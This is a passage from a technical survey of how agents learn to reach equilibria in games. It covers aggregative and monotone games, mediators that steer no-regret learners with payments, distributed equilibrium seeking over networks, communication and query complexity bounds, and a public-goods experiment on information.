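A game is strictly monotone if the left side is positive whenever x and y differ, and strongly monotone if the left side is at least μ times the squared distance between them, for some μ > 0. In the example, if dᵢ is the difference between firm i's two outputs, the left side is the sum of the dᵢ² plus the square of the sum of the dᵢ, so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 1. A strictly monotone game has at most one Nash equilibrium, so the agents can't end up at the wrong one. The game of the two technical standards has three equilibria and isn't monotone, and no method in this family, including a price, would select (A,A)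 for the firms.

*Multi-Cluster Aggregative Games* (Chen and Yi, 2023) divides the central coordinator's job among several coordinators. The paper applies this to an energy system in which regions compete while the energy hubs within a region cooperate. Each region's price depends on its own average demand and, to a lesser extent, on other regions' averages. Each region has a coordinator that exchanges estimates of these averages with other coordinators and broadcasts them to its hubs. A hub never learns what an individual hub in another region is doing. In strongly monotone games whose payoffs vary smoothly enough, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

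A coordinator may also want to change the equilibrium. In *Social Optimization in Noncooperative Games under Central Regulation* (2025), a regulator adjusts a parameter of the game, lets the players settle, and observes their decisions. In the three-firm market, a regulator that doesn't know the firms' costs could introduce a tax on each unit. With no tax, the firms sell 6 units in total, and with a tax of 0.4 they sell 5.7. The regulator can infer that raising the tax by 1 lowers sales by 0.75, so it needs a tax of 2 to bring sales down to 4.5. It has to wait for the firms to come close to equilibrium after each change, or their continuing adjustment will distort its estimate of the tax's effect.

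### A public signal unrelated to the game

A coordinator can also be useful without receiving anything. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, study N agents that want to transmit on C channels, where C is at most N and a transmission succeeds only if no one else uses the channel. All agents observe a random signal with K possible values, such as the last digits of a stock price. Each agent keeps a table with one entry per signal value, either a channel or "stay quiet", and starts with random channels. When a signal value comes up, the agent follows its entry and then updates it:

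- After a successful transmission, it keeps the entry.
- After a collision, it changes the entry to "stay quiet" with probability p.
- If it stayed quiet, it listens to one random channel, and if that channel was free, it enters that channel.

An agent receives one bit per round, either "success or collision" or "free or busy". Suppose two agents share one channel and each backs off after a collision with probability p = 1/2. With probability 1/2, exactly one backs off and the other gets the channel. With probability 1/4, neither backs off and they collide again. With probability 1/4, both back off, leaving the channel idle for a round before they collide again. On average, the agents waste 2.5 rounds for each signal value.

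For every signal value, the agents settle on a pure equilibrium in which each channel has exactly one user. Without a signal, the same agents would use the channels forever. With many signal values, different agents get the channels for different values, so each gets a turn. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which equals 1 when everyone gets the same share. With N agents, C channels and K signal values, the index is CK/(CK + N − C). For ten agents and one channel, it is 0.1 with a single signal value, 0.53 with ten, and 0.9 with 81. The expected learning time is polynomial in K and C and logarithmic in N.

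The result is a correlated equilibrium. The random signal contains no information about what anyone should do, so the agents have to learn a meaning for it, which is only possible if they are willing to yield. An agent that never backs off wins the channel for every signal value, and the others do best to stay quiet. Newcomers also cause difficulties. If they start by transmitting on every signal value, they are very aggressive. If they start with only as many signal values as a fair share would give them, they collide every time they transmit, while each established agent collides only occasionally, so the newcomers back off more and end up with less than that share.

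### Recommendations and payments

A mediator that cannot command agents may still be able to pay them. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that each agent's average regret vanishes, with payments counted as part of its payoff. The mediator has a pure equilibrium as its target and promises each agent

- α if everyone plays their target action,
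- 1 + α if the agent plays its target action but someone else does not, and
- nothing if the agent plays something else.

Suppose the two firms choosing a standard are at (B,B) and the mediator wants them at (A,A). With the promised payments, playing A earns 0.9 + α against A and 1.1 + α against B, while playing B still earns 0.6 against A and 0.5 against B. A is better whatever the other firm does, so any low-regret learner will move to it. The mediator owes a firm the large payment only when the other firm plays B. Once both play A, it pays each firm just α.

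The mediator must observe everyone's actions and know the game well enough to be sure that its target is an equilibrium. It must also know a bound on the agents' regret, which determines how small α can be, but it doesn't need to know how they learn. With two agents whose regret is at most √T over a million rounds, α is about 0.09. The theorem guarantees that payments average at most 0.18 per agent and that the firms are away from (A,A) in at most 9 per cent of rounds. Both bounds shrink like T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

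Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every group of low-regret learners, so the total paid must keep growing. Suppose the firms prefer to stay at (B,B) and the mediator has a budget of 100. Whenever the promised payments would make one firm want to leave, the firms play a joint action that pays out more than one half in total. The budget runs out after at most 200 such rounds. The regret from those rounds is bounded, so it is negligible in a long enough game, and the firms can spend the remaining rounds at (B,B).

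Payments alone also cannot keep agents at every mixed equilibrium, so the mediator must be able to send recommendations too. Following the recommendation is then a pure strategy, so the same kind of payment works for it. This lets the mediator steer agents to outcomes like the half-and-quarters distribution in the output game, which a public announcement could not sustain.

Games with several moves are harder to steer because a mediator usually sees only the moves the agents made, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which n players earn the most if all of them cooperate. To attract a player who expects the others not to cooperate, the mediator has to pay at a point that play rarely reaches, because paying anywhere else would also mean paying at the target. The more rarely play reaches that point, the larger the payment must be, so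 no fixed cap on payments per round works for all such games. If the cap can grow slowly with T, steering is possible, but the guaranteed rate drops to T^(−1/8).

### Learning payoffs by paying

The 2023 mediator had to know the game, but the centre in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not initially know the agents' payoffs and infers them from how the agents behave when paid.

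Suppose an agent has two actions worth 0.6 and 0.2 to it, and the centre wants to learn the difference. A learning agent reacts to the whole history of payments, so if the centre raises the payment for the second action until the agent switches, the agent may switch late. The centre instead runs its own learning algorithm, which chooses payments to minimise the agent's total reward. This is a zero-sum game between centre and agent. At its equilibrium, the centre pays 0.4 more for the second action than for the first, which offsets the difference in payoffs, so it can infer that difference from its average payments. With several agents, the centre uses private signals to separate their learning and study one agent at a time.

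By observing behaviour alone, the centre can learn only the differences in payoff between an agent's own actions. It cannot tell whether the two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.5. The differences are enough to find equilibria, but not to compare their welfare. Suppose each firm in the game of the two standards earned 0.5 more whenever the other firm played B. Neither firm's incentives would change, because neither controls the other's action. But (B,B) would now give each firm 1.0, while (A,A) would still give each 0.9. The centre can't distinguish this game from the original, so it cannot tell which equilibrium is better for the firms. In the 2025 paper, the centre steers towards its own objective, which it knows.

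*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the number of rounds and extends the method to games with several moves, where the mediator sees only what happened in each round. The table compares the bounds for learning the payoff differences to within 0.05, omitting constants. M is the number of joint actions, and the last column is for ten agents with two actions each.

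| Method | Bound for n agents with m actions each, accuracy ε | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | (nm³M⁵ + m²M⁴n⁴)/ε² | about 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | Mn³/ε² | about 4 × 10⁸ |

Yorulmaz and Başar then combine learning, computing the mediator's best equilibrium, and steering in one procedure. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after T rounds the distance from the target shrinks like T^(−1/4) and average payments like T^(−1/8). At these rates, the distance takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, and average payments take 100 million. The guarantee requires each agent to keep a separate learning record for each context the mediator announces and to start afresh in each new one.

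An agent can still deceive such a mediator by playing as a learner with different payoffs would. But it loses some payoff whenever this means playing against its own interest, whereas submitting a false written report does not itself reduce its payoff.

### Estimating the total with neighbours

Agents without a centre can estimate the total by talking to their neighbours. In the algorithm of Koshal and colleagues, each agent i keeps an estimate vᵢ of the average action and starts with its own action. In each round it takes three steps:

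1. It averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates, using fixed weights. Call the result v̂ᵢ.
2. It takes the same gradient step as before, using N × v̂ᵢ in place of the true total, where N is the number of agents.
3. It sets its new estimate to v̂ᵢ plus the change in its own action.

Suppose the three firms are connected in a line, so that firm 2 talks to both others but firms 1 and 3 do not talk to each other. Each firm gives a weight of 1/3 to each neighbour and the rest to itself. Starting again from outputs of 0, 1 and 2, the averaged estimates are 1/3, 1 and 5/3. Firm 1 therefore estimates the total as 1 and firm 3 estimates it as 5, while firm 2 correctly estimates it as 3.

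| | Outputs of firms 1, 2 and 3 | True total | Totals that the firms act on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 3, 5 |
| After round 1 | 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 | 5.4 | 5.27, 5.40, 5.53 |
| After round 2 | 1.67, 1.96, 2.25 | 5.88 | 6.00, 5.88, 5.76 |

The estimates improve because of the third step. The weights each agent gives out add up to 1, as do the weights it receives, so averaging leaves the sum of the estimates unchanged. Adding each agent's own change then keeps that sum equal to the sum of the actions. The outputs happen to even out faster here than with a central coordinator, because firm 1 underestimated the total and so expanded more quickly. From a different start, the errors could have slowed the firms down.

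Koshal and colleagues prove that the actions converge to the equilibrium if the game is strictly monotone, payoffs are smooth, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The network may change from round to round and need not be connected in any single round, as long as the links that appear within some fixed number of rounds together connect everyone. In another version, one random pair of neighbours exchanges information at a time.

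The same bookkeeping makes the method vulnerable to a single lie. If firm 1 starts with an estimate 3 units above its actual output, the sum of the estimates stays 3 too high forever, and firms 2 and 3 eventually act as if the total were 3 units larger than it is. If firm 1 secretly corrects its own figure, the outputs settle at 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and the price at 5.5. Firm 1 then earns 12.25 instead of 4, and the others earn 1.75 each. They could catch the lie by checking the actual price against their estimates, but an agent that can observe the price doesn't need the messages.

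### Estimating everyone's actions

In most games the total isn't enough, and an agent needs to know who did what. Control theorists call the setting in which agents see only some of the others' actions "partial-decision information". Gadjov and Pavel (2017), in *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks*, give each agent an estimate of every agent's action. Let e(i,j) be agent i's estimate of agent j's action, with e(i,i) being its own actual action. In continuous time, the rule is:

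- for another agent j, e(i,j) moves at a speed equal to the sum of e(k,j) − e(i,j) over i's neighbours k;
- agent i's own action moves at a speed equal to the sum of e(k,i) − e(i,i) over its neighbours k, minus the rate at which its own cost rises with its action, computed from its estimates.

The first rule pulls each estimate towards the neighbours' estimates. The second also pulls an agent's action towards its neighbours' estimates of that action. Gadjov and Pavel need this term to prove convergence when the estimates and the actions change at similar speeds.

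If each agent's cost is convex in its own action, the rule can only come to rest at a Nash equilibrium. Consider the sum of the speeds at which all the agents' estimates of agent j's action change, including the speed of j's own action. Each difference between neighbours appears twice in this sum with opposite signs, so these terms cancel and only j's cost term remains. At rest every speed is zero, so the cost term must be zero too. The differences between each agent's estimate and its neighbours' must then sum to zero, which on a connected network requires all estimates to be equal. Each agent therefore knows the true joint action and cannot lower its cost by a small change in its own action. Because its cost is convex, a large change can't lower it either.

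Whether the agents reach equilibrium depends on the game and the network. If a monotonicity condition holds for the payoffs even when the agents' estimates are wrong, the agents reach equilibrium on any connected network. This condition is strong, and the three-firm market does not meet it. Gadjov and Pavel's second theorem needs only a strongly monotone game with costs that change smoothly, but the network must be well connected, with λ₂ > θ²/μ + θ. Here λ₂ measures connectivity and is positive exactly when the network is connected, μ is the strong monotonicity constant, and θ limits how fast the agents' cost rates can change with the actions and estimates.

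For the three firms, μ = 1 and θ = 4, so λ₂ > 20 is sufficient for convergence. The value of λ₂ is only 1 when the firms are linked in a line, and 3 when all of them are linked to each other. The firms in a line still converge, because the nine estimates follow a linear system whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts, so the threshold is far from necessary. Agents can also meet it by exchanging messages faster than they change their actions, and the same paper proves convergence when the estimates adjust quickly enough.

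### What the missing centre costs

*Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Nedić, 2025) compares how fast different methods converge in strongly monotone games. The key quantity is γ = L/μ, where L limits how fast the agents' cost rates can change. In the three-firm market, γ is 4. The last column gives the number of rounds needed to shrink the error by a factor of 100, leaving out constants, some of which depend on the network.

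| What each agent sees | Error after k rounds | Rounds if γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All actions, best method | exp(−k/γ) | 18 |
| All actions, simple gradient steps | exp(−k/γ²) | 74 |
| Neighbours' messages, Tatarenko and Nedić's method | exp(−k/γ²) | 74 |
| Neighbours' messages, earlier gradient methods | exp(−k/γ⁴) | 1,179 |

The method averages estimates as before, but each gradient step also includes a correction based on the most recent change in the gradient. Messages between neighbours can therefore match simple gradient steps under full observation, but not the best full-observation method. The gap is larger in games that are monotone but not strongly monotone. There the standard error measure shrinks like 1/k under full observation and slightly more slowly than 1/√k with messages between neighbours. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 rounds with full observation and roughly 10,000 with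 messages. A value of g on this measure guarantees an equilibrium only to within the order of √g.

Message size also grows with the number of agents. With 1,000 agents, each must hold and send 1,000 estimates, whereas agents that need only a total each send one number.

Several papers loosen other assumptions. *On the Convergence of Discrete-Time Primal-Dual Algorithm for Distributed GNE Seeking* (2026) treats agents that share a constraint, such as the capacity of a pipeline, and has neighbours also exchange their current estimates of the price of using it. *Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses the danger that agents may break the constraint before their estimates agree. If a pipeline could carry 5.3 units, firm 1 in the example would estimate a total of 5.27 after the first round and see no problem, but the true total would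 be 5.4. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) considers agents that cannot set their actions directly because they control physical systems with unknown dynamics. In *Random Reshuffling-Based Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026), each agent works through its data in random order, which causes error in addition to that from disagreeing estimates. All four papers still assume that agents report their estimates truthfully.

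Pokou and Le Cadre (2026), in *Decentralized Learning of Belief-Dependent Generalized Nash Equilibria under Partial Observability*, study agents who are also uncertain about the payoffs. These agents see only their neighbours' actions, receive noisy signals and messages, and update their beliefs about an unknown parameter. In their simulations, the reliability of the signals mattered more for coordination than the number of sources each agent could observe.

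### Gradients from payoffs alone

All these methods assume that an agent can compute how its payoff would change with its action, so it must know its own payoff function. An agent that sees only the payoffs it receives can instead estimate how its payoff would change. It adds a small random amount, either δ or −δ, to its action and divides the resulting payoff by that amount.

Suppose a firm sells 1 unit, its rivals together sell 4, and δ is 0.1. If the firm tries 1.1, it earns 3.19 and its estimate is 31.9. If it tries 0.9, it earns 2.79 and its estimate is −27.9. The two estimates average 2, the correct rate, but each is off by about 30, so the firm has to take tiny steps and let the errors average out. If it also knew that it would have earned 3 without the change, it could divide the difference in earnings by the change and get 1.9 or 2.1. This two-point estimate is much more accurate,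 but it requires the payoffs of two joint actions that differ only by the random changes, and in a game the other players rarely keep their actions fixed.

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, prove that the error after t rounds shrinks almost like t^(−1/4) with one-point estimates and almost like t^(−1/2) with two-point estimates. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes about 100 million rounds with one-point estimates and about 10,000 with two-point estimates. The agents share a linear constraint, and they all see how far the group is from violating it. They don't need to exchange messages, because each agent can use this number to compute the same price for the constraint. In *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs* (Tatarenko and Hacker, 2025), each agent has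 its own constraint and sees only its own cost and how far it is from meeting that constraint.

One-point estimates are right on average only if the agents' random changes are independent. Suppose the firm's rivals always moved their total by 0.1 in the same direction as the firm. The firm would earn 3.08 or 2.88 and estimate a rate of 1 instead of 2, so it would expand more slowly than it should. A rival that could predict the firm's experiments would have an incentive to cause this. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) studies this weakness, which it calls exploratory coupling.

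Neighbours can also pass on payoffs instead of estimated actions. In *Cooperative Multi-player Bandit Optimization* (Bistritz and Bambos), each agent perturbs its action, observes its payoff, and sends neighbours a few recent payoffs, its own or others', labelled with their owner and age. The agent multiplies each payoff it knows by its own past perturbation to estimate how its action affects the sum of everyone's payoffs. Because it hears from some agents more often than from others, it divides each payoff by the estimated probability of receiving it. If the sum of payoffs is concave, the agents reach its maximum with probability one, although none knows any payoff function or sees anyone else's actions.

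This maximises welfare rather than seeking an equilibrium, and who benefits depends on whose payoffs the agents count. If the three firms used it, they would cut their total sales from 6 to 4, which would raise their joint profit from 12 to 16 and the price their customers pay from 4 to 6 per unit.

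## How much communication and time does reaching an equilibrium take?

A method that sends only one bit per round may need far more rounds than one that sends whole payoff functions, so the total number of bits exchanged gives a common measure. Communication complexity is the smallest number of bits that parties with private inputs must exchange to solve a problem, using the best procedure on the hardest input. It ignores computation and assumes that everyone follows the procedure honestly, so a lower bound also holds for agents that compute more slowly or cooperate less.

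In a game, each agent's private input is its payoff function. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm first applied communication complexity to learning in two-agent games, and Hart and Mansour (2007) extended it to many agents in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*.

### Actions as messages

Agents that see each other's actions are communicating, even if they don't intend to. If 30 agents have two actions each, one round reveals at most 30 bits, so a problem that requires B bits of communication takes at least B/30 rounds. It takes at most B rounds, because the agents can encode messages in their actions and send at least one bit per round.

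The bound also covers agents that see less. A payoff-only agent observes only its own payoff. An agent that knows its payoff function and sees the joint action can compute that payoff and imitate the payoff-only agent, so the payoff-only agent cannot be faster.

Many learning rules give no signal when play reaches an equilibrium, whereas Hart and Mansour's procedures must end with an answer. This difference matters little for pure equilibria, because agents that know their own payoff functions can check a joint action with one bit each, sent to indicate whether the agent is playing a best reply. In a game with two actions per agent, checking after every round at most doubles the number of bits sent.

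### Hiding an equilibrium among the joint actions

Hart and Mansour prove that n agents with two actions each need on the order of 2ⁿ bits to find a pure Nash equilibrium or show that none exists. Up to a constant factor, 30 agents need about 1.07 billion bits, or 36 million rounds, which would take more than a year at one round per second. Sixty agents would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ rounds.

The proof starts from a problem called set disjointness. Alice and Bob each hold some of the items on a list of K, and they want to know whether they have any in common. In the worst case they must exchange K bits, as many as Alice would need to describe her whole set.

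The proof uses only the cases in which Bob holds exactly the items that Alice lacks. There are 2^K such cases, and the correct answer is always "nothing in common". With fewer than K bits, two of these cases would produce the same messages. Suppose Alice holds the set T in one and the set U in the other. Each person's messages depend only on their own set and the messages so far, so they would also send the same messages if Alice held T and Bob held everything outside U, or if Alice held U and Bob held everything outside T. But T and U differ, so Alice and Bob share an item in at least one of these mixed cases, and they would wrongly answer "nothing in common".

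Hart and Mansour turn this problem into a game whose joint actions are the items, so K = 2ⁿ. They split the agents into two equal teams, with at least two agents in each. Alice's set determines the payoffs of team 1 and Bob's set those of team 2:

- If the joint action is in the team's set, every member earns 2.
- Otherwise, two designated members play matching pennies. One earns 1 if their actions match, and the other earns 1 if they differ. Everyone else on the team earns 0.

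A joint action in both sets is an equilibrium because everyone earns the maximum. Any other joint action is outside at least one team's set, and one of that team's two designated members earns 0 but would earn at least 1 by switching. The pure equilibria are therefore exactly the items that Alice and Bob have in common.

Suppose there are four agents, with agents 1 and 2 on team 1 and agents 3 and 4 on team 2. Agents 1 and 3 want to match their teammates. Alice's set contains AAAA and ABBA, and Bob's contains ABBA and BBBB.

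| Joint action | Agents 1 and 2 earn | Agents 3 and 4 earn | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | Agent 4 |
| BBBB | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | Agent 2 |
| ABAB | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Agents 1 and 3 |
| ABBA | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | Nobody |

Alice can work out team 1's payoffs by herself, and Bob can work out team 2's. They could therefore find an equilibrium by having Alice play for all of team 1 and Bob for all of team 2, and they could tell from the equilibrium whether their sets overlap. Checking for overlap takes 2ⁿ bits of communication, so finding an equilibrium does too.

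Exhaustive search is not much worse than this bound. The agents could go through the joint actions in an agreed order, each using its action in every round to signal whether its part of the next joint action would be a best reply. Thirty agents would finish in 1.07 billion rounds, 30 times the bound. Ten agents would need 1,024 rounds, while the random search with a two-round memory takes about a million. Exhaustive search requires the agents to agree beforehand on the order and on what the signals mean.

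These hard games are contrived, but random games are hard too. Hart and Mansour let a fair coin decide, for each agent and each combination of the others' actions, which of the agent's two actions is better. The expected number of bits the agents must exchange is still of order 2ⁿ. Most of that communication is needed to establish that no pure equilibrium exists, which is true of a fixed share of these games regardless of the number of agents.

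### Games that are sure to have a pure equilibrium

A game has the finite improvement property if agents that switch actions one at a time, each to raise its own payoff, must eventually stop. They stop at a pure equilibrium, so one always exists. Hart and Mansour show that finding it can still take on the order of 2^(n/2) bits of communication when there are n agents with four actions each. In their game, the equilibrium lies on a long closed route through the joint actions. All agents want to be on the route, and only one or two particular agents can gain by moving along it.

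This bound is low in small games. For 30 agents, it is about 33,000 bits, or 550 rounds at 60 bits per round. For 100 agents, it is more than 5 × 10¹² rounds.

In exact potential games, such as commuter congestion, a shared function called the potential changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any agent that switches. Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan (2018), in *The Communication Complexity of Local Search*, show that agents can check whether a game has this form with little communication. Yet finding a pure equilibrium among n agents takes at least 2^(cn) bits for some constant c > 0, even if the agents may randomise and occasionally make errors. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, prove that the number of bits still grows exponentially in √n when mixed equilibria are accepted.

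### Mixed and approximate equilibria

For mixed equilibria in general games, Hart and Mansour modify Jordan's ring. Every agent wants to match the previous agent in the ring, except agent 2, which wants to differ from agent 1. When agents 1 and 2 both play A, agent 2 also earns a bonus that depends on what the other n − 2 agents play. In the only equilibrium, agent 1 plays A with probability 1/(2 − μ), where μ is the average bonus over all 2^(n−2) combinations of the others' actions. Everyone else plays A half the time.

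Only agent 2 knows the bonuses. Hart and Mansour choose them so that each possible bonus table gives a different μ, which means agent 1 must in effect learn the whole table. For 30 agents, the table is 268 million bits. Agent 2 reveals one bit per round, so learning it takes 268 million rounds.

But agents rarely need so much precision. If agent 2 sent μ to the nearest hundredth, which takes seven bits, agent 1 could choose a probability that lets agent 2 gain less than 0.005 by deviating. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) points out that the bound depends on probabilities with exponentially long descriptions, which an approximate equilibrium does not need. Hart and Mansour left the approximate case open.

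Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein resolved it in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, which proves the exponential bound on rounds mentioned earlier. The bound holds for some small constant ε, and even if a share ε of the agents may play anything at all. An approximate equilibrium always exists and is easy to check, so the proof has to hide its location. It does this in four steps:

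1. Take a network with exponentially many points and a path that starts at a known one. A look at a point reveals only whether the path passes through it and which points come before and after. Finding an end of the path takes exponentially many looks.
2. Split the information about each point between Alice and Bob so that neither can read it alone. A general theorem then turns the bound on looks into a bound on bits.
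3. Convert the path into a continuous function f that moves every point of a many-dimensional space noticeably, except near an end of the path.
4. Let Alice choose a point x and Bob a point y. Alice earns more the closer x is to y, and Bob earns more the closer y is to f(x). In an approximate equilibrium, x, y and f(x) nearly coincide, so the players have found an end.

Neither player knows f, so the game also rewards them for announcing the information they hold. In the version with many two-action agents, groups of agents choose the points together.

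For two agents with N actions each, the same method gives a lower bound of some small power of N. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) raises the bound to almost N², which is about the communication needed to send a whole payoff table. If N is 1,000, that is roughly a million bits. Each round reveals about 20 bits, so the agents would need about 50,000 rounds.

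These theorems apply to a small constant ε, which limits their relevance to practice. For payoffs between 0 and 1, two agents can reach an ε-equilibrium with ε of about 0.382 by exchanging a number of bits that grows only as a power of log N. These results do not show at what ε between the small constant and 0.382 the required communication rises.

*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers larger tolerances, but for computing time instead of bits of communication. It shows that for every fixed ε below 1, there is a fixed number of agents for which no polynomial-time algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in every game, provided that a hypothesis called PPAD-ETH is true. Bounds on communication don't depend on such hypotheses, which may turn out to be false. Deng and colleagues note that recent preprints by OpenAI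 and by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, report refutations of the related exponential time hypothesis, based on faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas. The reported savings do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because its original version already allows for savings of that size.

### Counting payoff look-ups

Query complexity counts how many payoffs an algorithm must look up and, like communication complexity, ignores computation. In *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, Hart and Nisan (2013) let an algorithm name a joint action and learn each agent's payoff. Agents could send each answer in a few bits, so a problem that needs many bits of communication also needs many look-ups. But a problem can need many look-ups and only a few bits, as exact correlated equilibrium does.

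Hart and Mansour show that agents can find an exact correlated equilibrium by communicating a number of bits polynomial in n and in the number of bits in each payoff. All agents run Christos Papadimitriou's algorithm, which generates a mixed strategy for every agent at each step. Each agent then broadcasts its expected payoff if they all played these strategies. The length of the payoff tables therefore cannot be the reason Nash equilibria require so much communication. But to compute one expected payoff, an agent may have to read all 2ⁿ entries of its table. Hart and Nisan prove that the number of entries agents must read to find an exact correlated equilibrium is exponential in n.

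An algorithm without randomness provably needs exponentially many payoff look-ups, even to find an approximate correlated equilibrium. Only randomised algorithms that accept an approximation can succeed with few look-ups. With n agents, m actions per agent and an approximation error of ε, regret-based learning needs at most 32nm ln(2nm)/ε² look-ups on average. For 30 agents with two actions each and ε = 0.05, that is about 3.7 million, or one in every 8,800 of the game's 32 billion payoffs.

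*Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2013) shows that randomness does not help in the same way with Nash equilibria. Its main theorem gives an exponential lower bound on payoff queries for a stricter kind of approximation, in which every action an agent ever plays must be within ε of a best reply. Later work extended the bound to ordinary ε-equilibria. The bound limits how quickly a learning rule can reach equilibrium if it looks up few payoffs per round. Regret matching, better-reply rules and many models of evolution look up at most nm payoffs per round. Unlike the communication bounds, this one also applies when agents can see one another's payoffs.

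The constants are poor, as Babichenko acknowledges. For two-action games with n agents, he proves a lower bound of 2^(n/22,170) look-ups when ε is one in 14 million. For 30 agents this is about one look-up, so it rules nothing out. The bound reaches a billion look-ups only at about 665,000 agents.

The table compares the costs of approximate equilibria for two agents with N actions each, when ε is a small constant.

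| Equilibrium | Bits | Payoff look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Almost N² | Almost N² |
| Correlated | At most about N log N | Nearly proportional to N |
| Coarse correlated | A power of log N | Nearly proportional to N |

Most entries come from Göös and Rubinstein. The upper bound on look-ups for correlated equilibrium comes from *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023). This bound includes log N raised to a power that grows like 1/ε, so it is useful only for fairly large ε.

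Reading a few payoffs before guessing an approximate equilibrium barely improves the worst-case chance of being right over reading none. *Sharp Bounds for Selector Advice and Oblivious Equilibrium Search* (2026) shows this for algorithms that read fewer payoffs than any fixed power of N.

### Few bits per round, many rounds

A lower bound on the total bits agents must exchange gives a minimum number of rounds, if we know how many bits they reveal per round. The table divides 2³⁰ bits among 30 agents, leaving out constant factors.

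| Each agent reveals per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| One bit | 36 million |
| A 32-bit number | 1.1 million |
| One kilobyte | 4,500 |
| One megabyte | 5 |

If each agent broadcasts one extra bit per round, as in SBC-PE, each round reveals 60 bits, which lowers the minimum only to 18 million rounds. SBC-PE's exploration can take far longer, as its theorem's values for ten agents showed.

A billion bits is 134 megabytes. Computers can exchange that much in seconds, but people who communicate only through their choices of route could not do it in a lifetime of commuting. Even a fast channel soon becomes too slow as the number of agents grows. With 60 agents, the total is 144 million gigabytes.

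Prior knowledge can save much more communication. Anyone who knows a pure equilibrium of the 30-agent game can announce it in 30 bits, and the agents can confirm it with 30 more.

### Games that are much easier

Exponential bounds apply to the hardest games in a class, and a class can become easy if agents need to reach only an approximate equilibrium. In an exact potential game with n agents and payoffs between 0 and 1, agents reach an ε-equilibrium after at most n/ε switches if each switch gains the agent more than ε. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that best replies take on the order of n/ε steps. The bound holds because changing one agent's action changes the potential by at most 1, and at most n such changes turn any joint action into any other, so the potential's highest and lowest values differ by at most n. Since each switch raises the potential by more than ε, there can be at most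 n/ε switches.

For 30 commuters and ε = 0.05, this allows 600 switches. If the commuters take turns and each switches only when doing so would gain more than 0.05, they finish within about 18,000 rounds. The exponential lower bounds for potential games apply to reaching an exact equilibrium or one with an exponentially small ε, so they are consistent with this result.

Two-agent zero-sum games are also easy. If each query reveals what every action would earn against a chosen mixed strategy, standard methods need about 1/ε queries to find an ε-equilibrium. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) reduces this to about ε^(−8/9). At ε = 0.01, that is about 60 queries instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. According to *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026), a lower bound that Kornowski and Shamir proved that year matches the best newer algorithm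 up to logarithmic factors.

Other games are easy to communicate because their payoff functions are short. Suppose there are 30 agents with two actions each, and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of three known others. Each payoff function then has 16 entries. At ten bits per entry, the agents can report all their payoff functions in 4,800 bits, which takes 160 rounds. If payoffs instead depend only on an agent's own action and how many others play A, each function has 60 entries and the reports take 600 rounds.

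An equilibrium can be hard to compute even when the payoff functions are short enough for every agent to know the whole game. Deng and colleagues cite Rubinstein's proof that finding an ε-equilibrium, for a small enough constant ε, is PPAD-hard even when each agent has two actions and interacts with only three others. In large sparse games, computing time may therefore limit the agents long before bandwidth does.

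## What happens in experiments when agents get more or less information?

The theorems so far assume that agents follow a given rule correctly. Experiments show how people and existing programs play when researchers change what they can observe but keep the game the same. Extra information moves play towards equilibrium in some of these experiments and away from it in others.

### People who do not know they are in a game

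In *Learning in a black box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) had 236 people play a public-goods game. In every round, a computer put them into new random groups of four and gave each person 40 coins, any number of which they could put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 in some games and by 6.4 in others, then split it equally among the four.

A contributed coin therefore returns 0.4 coins to the person who gives it when the multiplier is 1.6, and 1.6 coins when it is 6.4. In equilibrium, everyone contributes nothing in the first game and everything in the second, because these are the best choices whatever the others do. Each subject played both games for 20 rounds in the least informed condition and for another 20 rounds in one of two better informed conditions. The order varied between sessions.

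| Condition | What subjects knew |
|---|---|
| Black box | That a "box" turned coins into other amounts of coins, partly at random; their own payoffs |
| Grey box | Only their own payoffs, but they had already played the game with its rules explained |
| Standard | The rules, and what their group contributed each round |
| Enhanced | The same as in the standard condition, and the others' payoffs |

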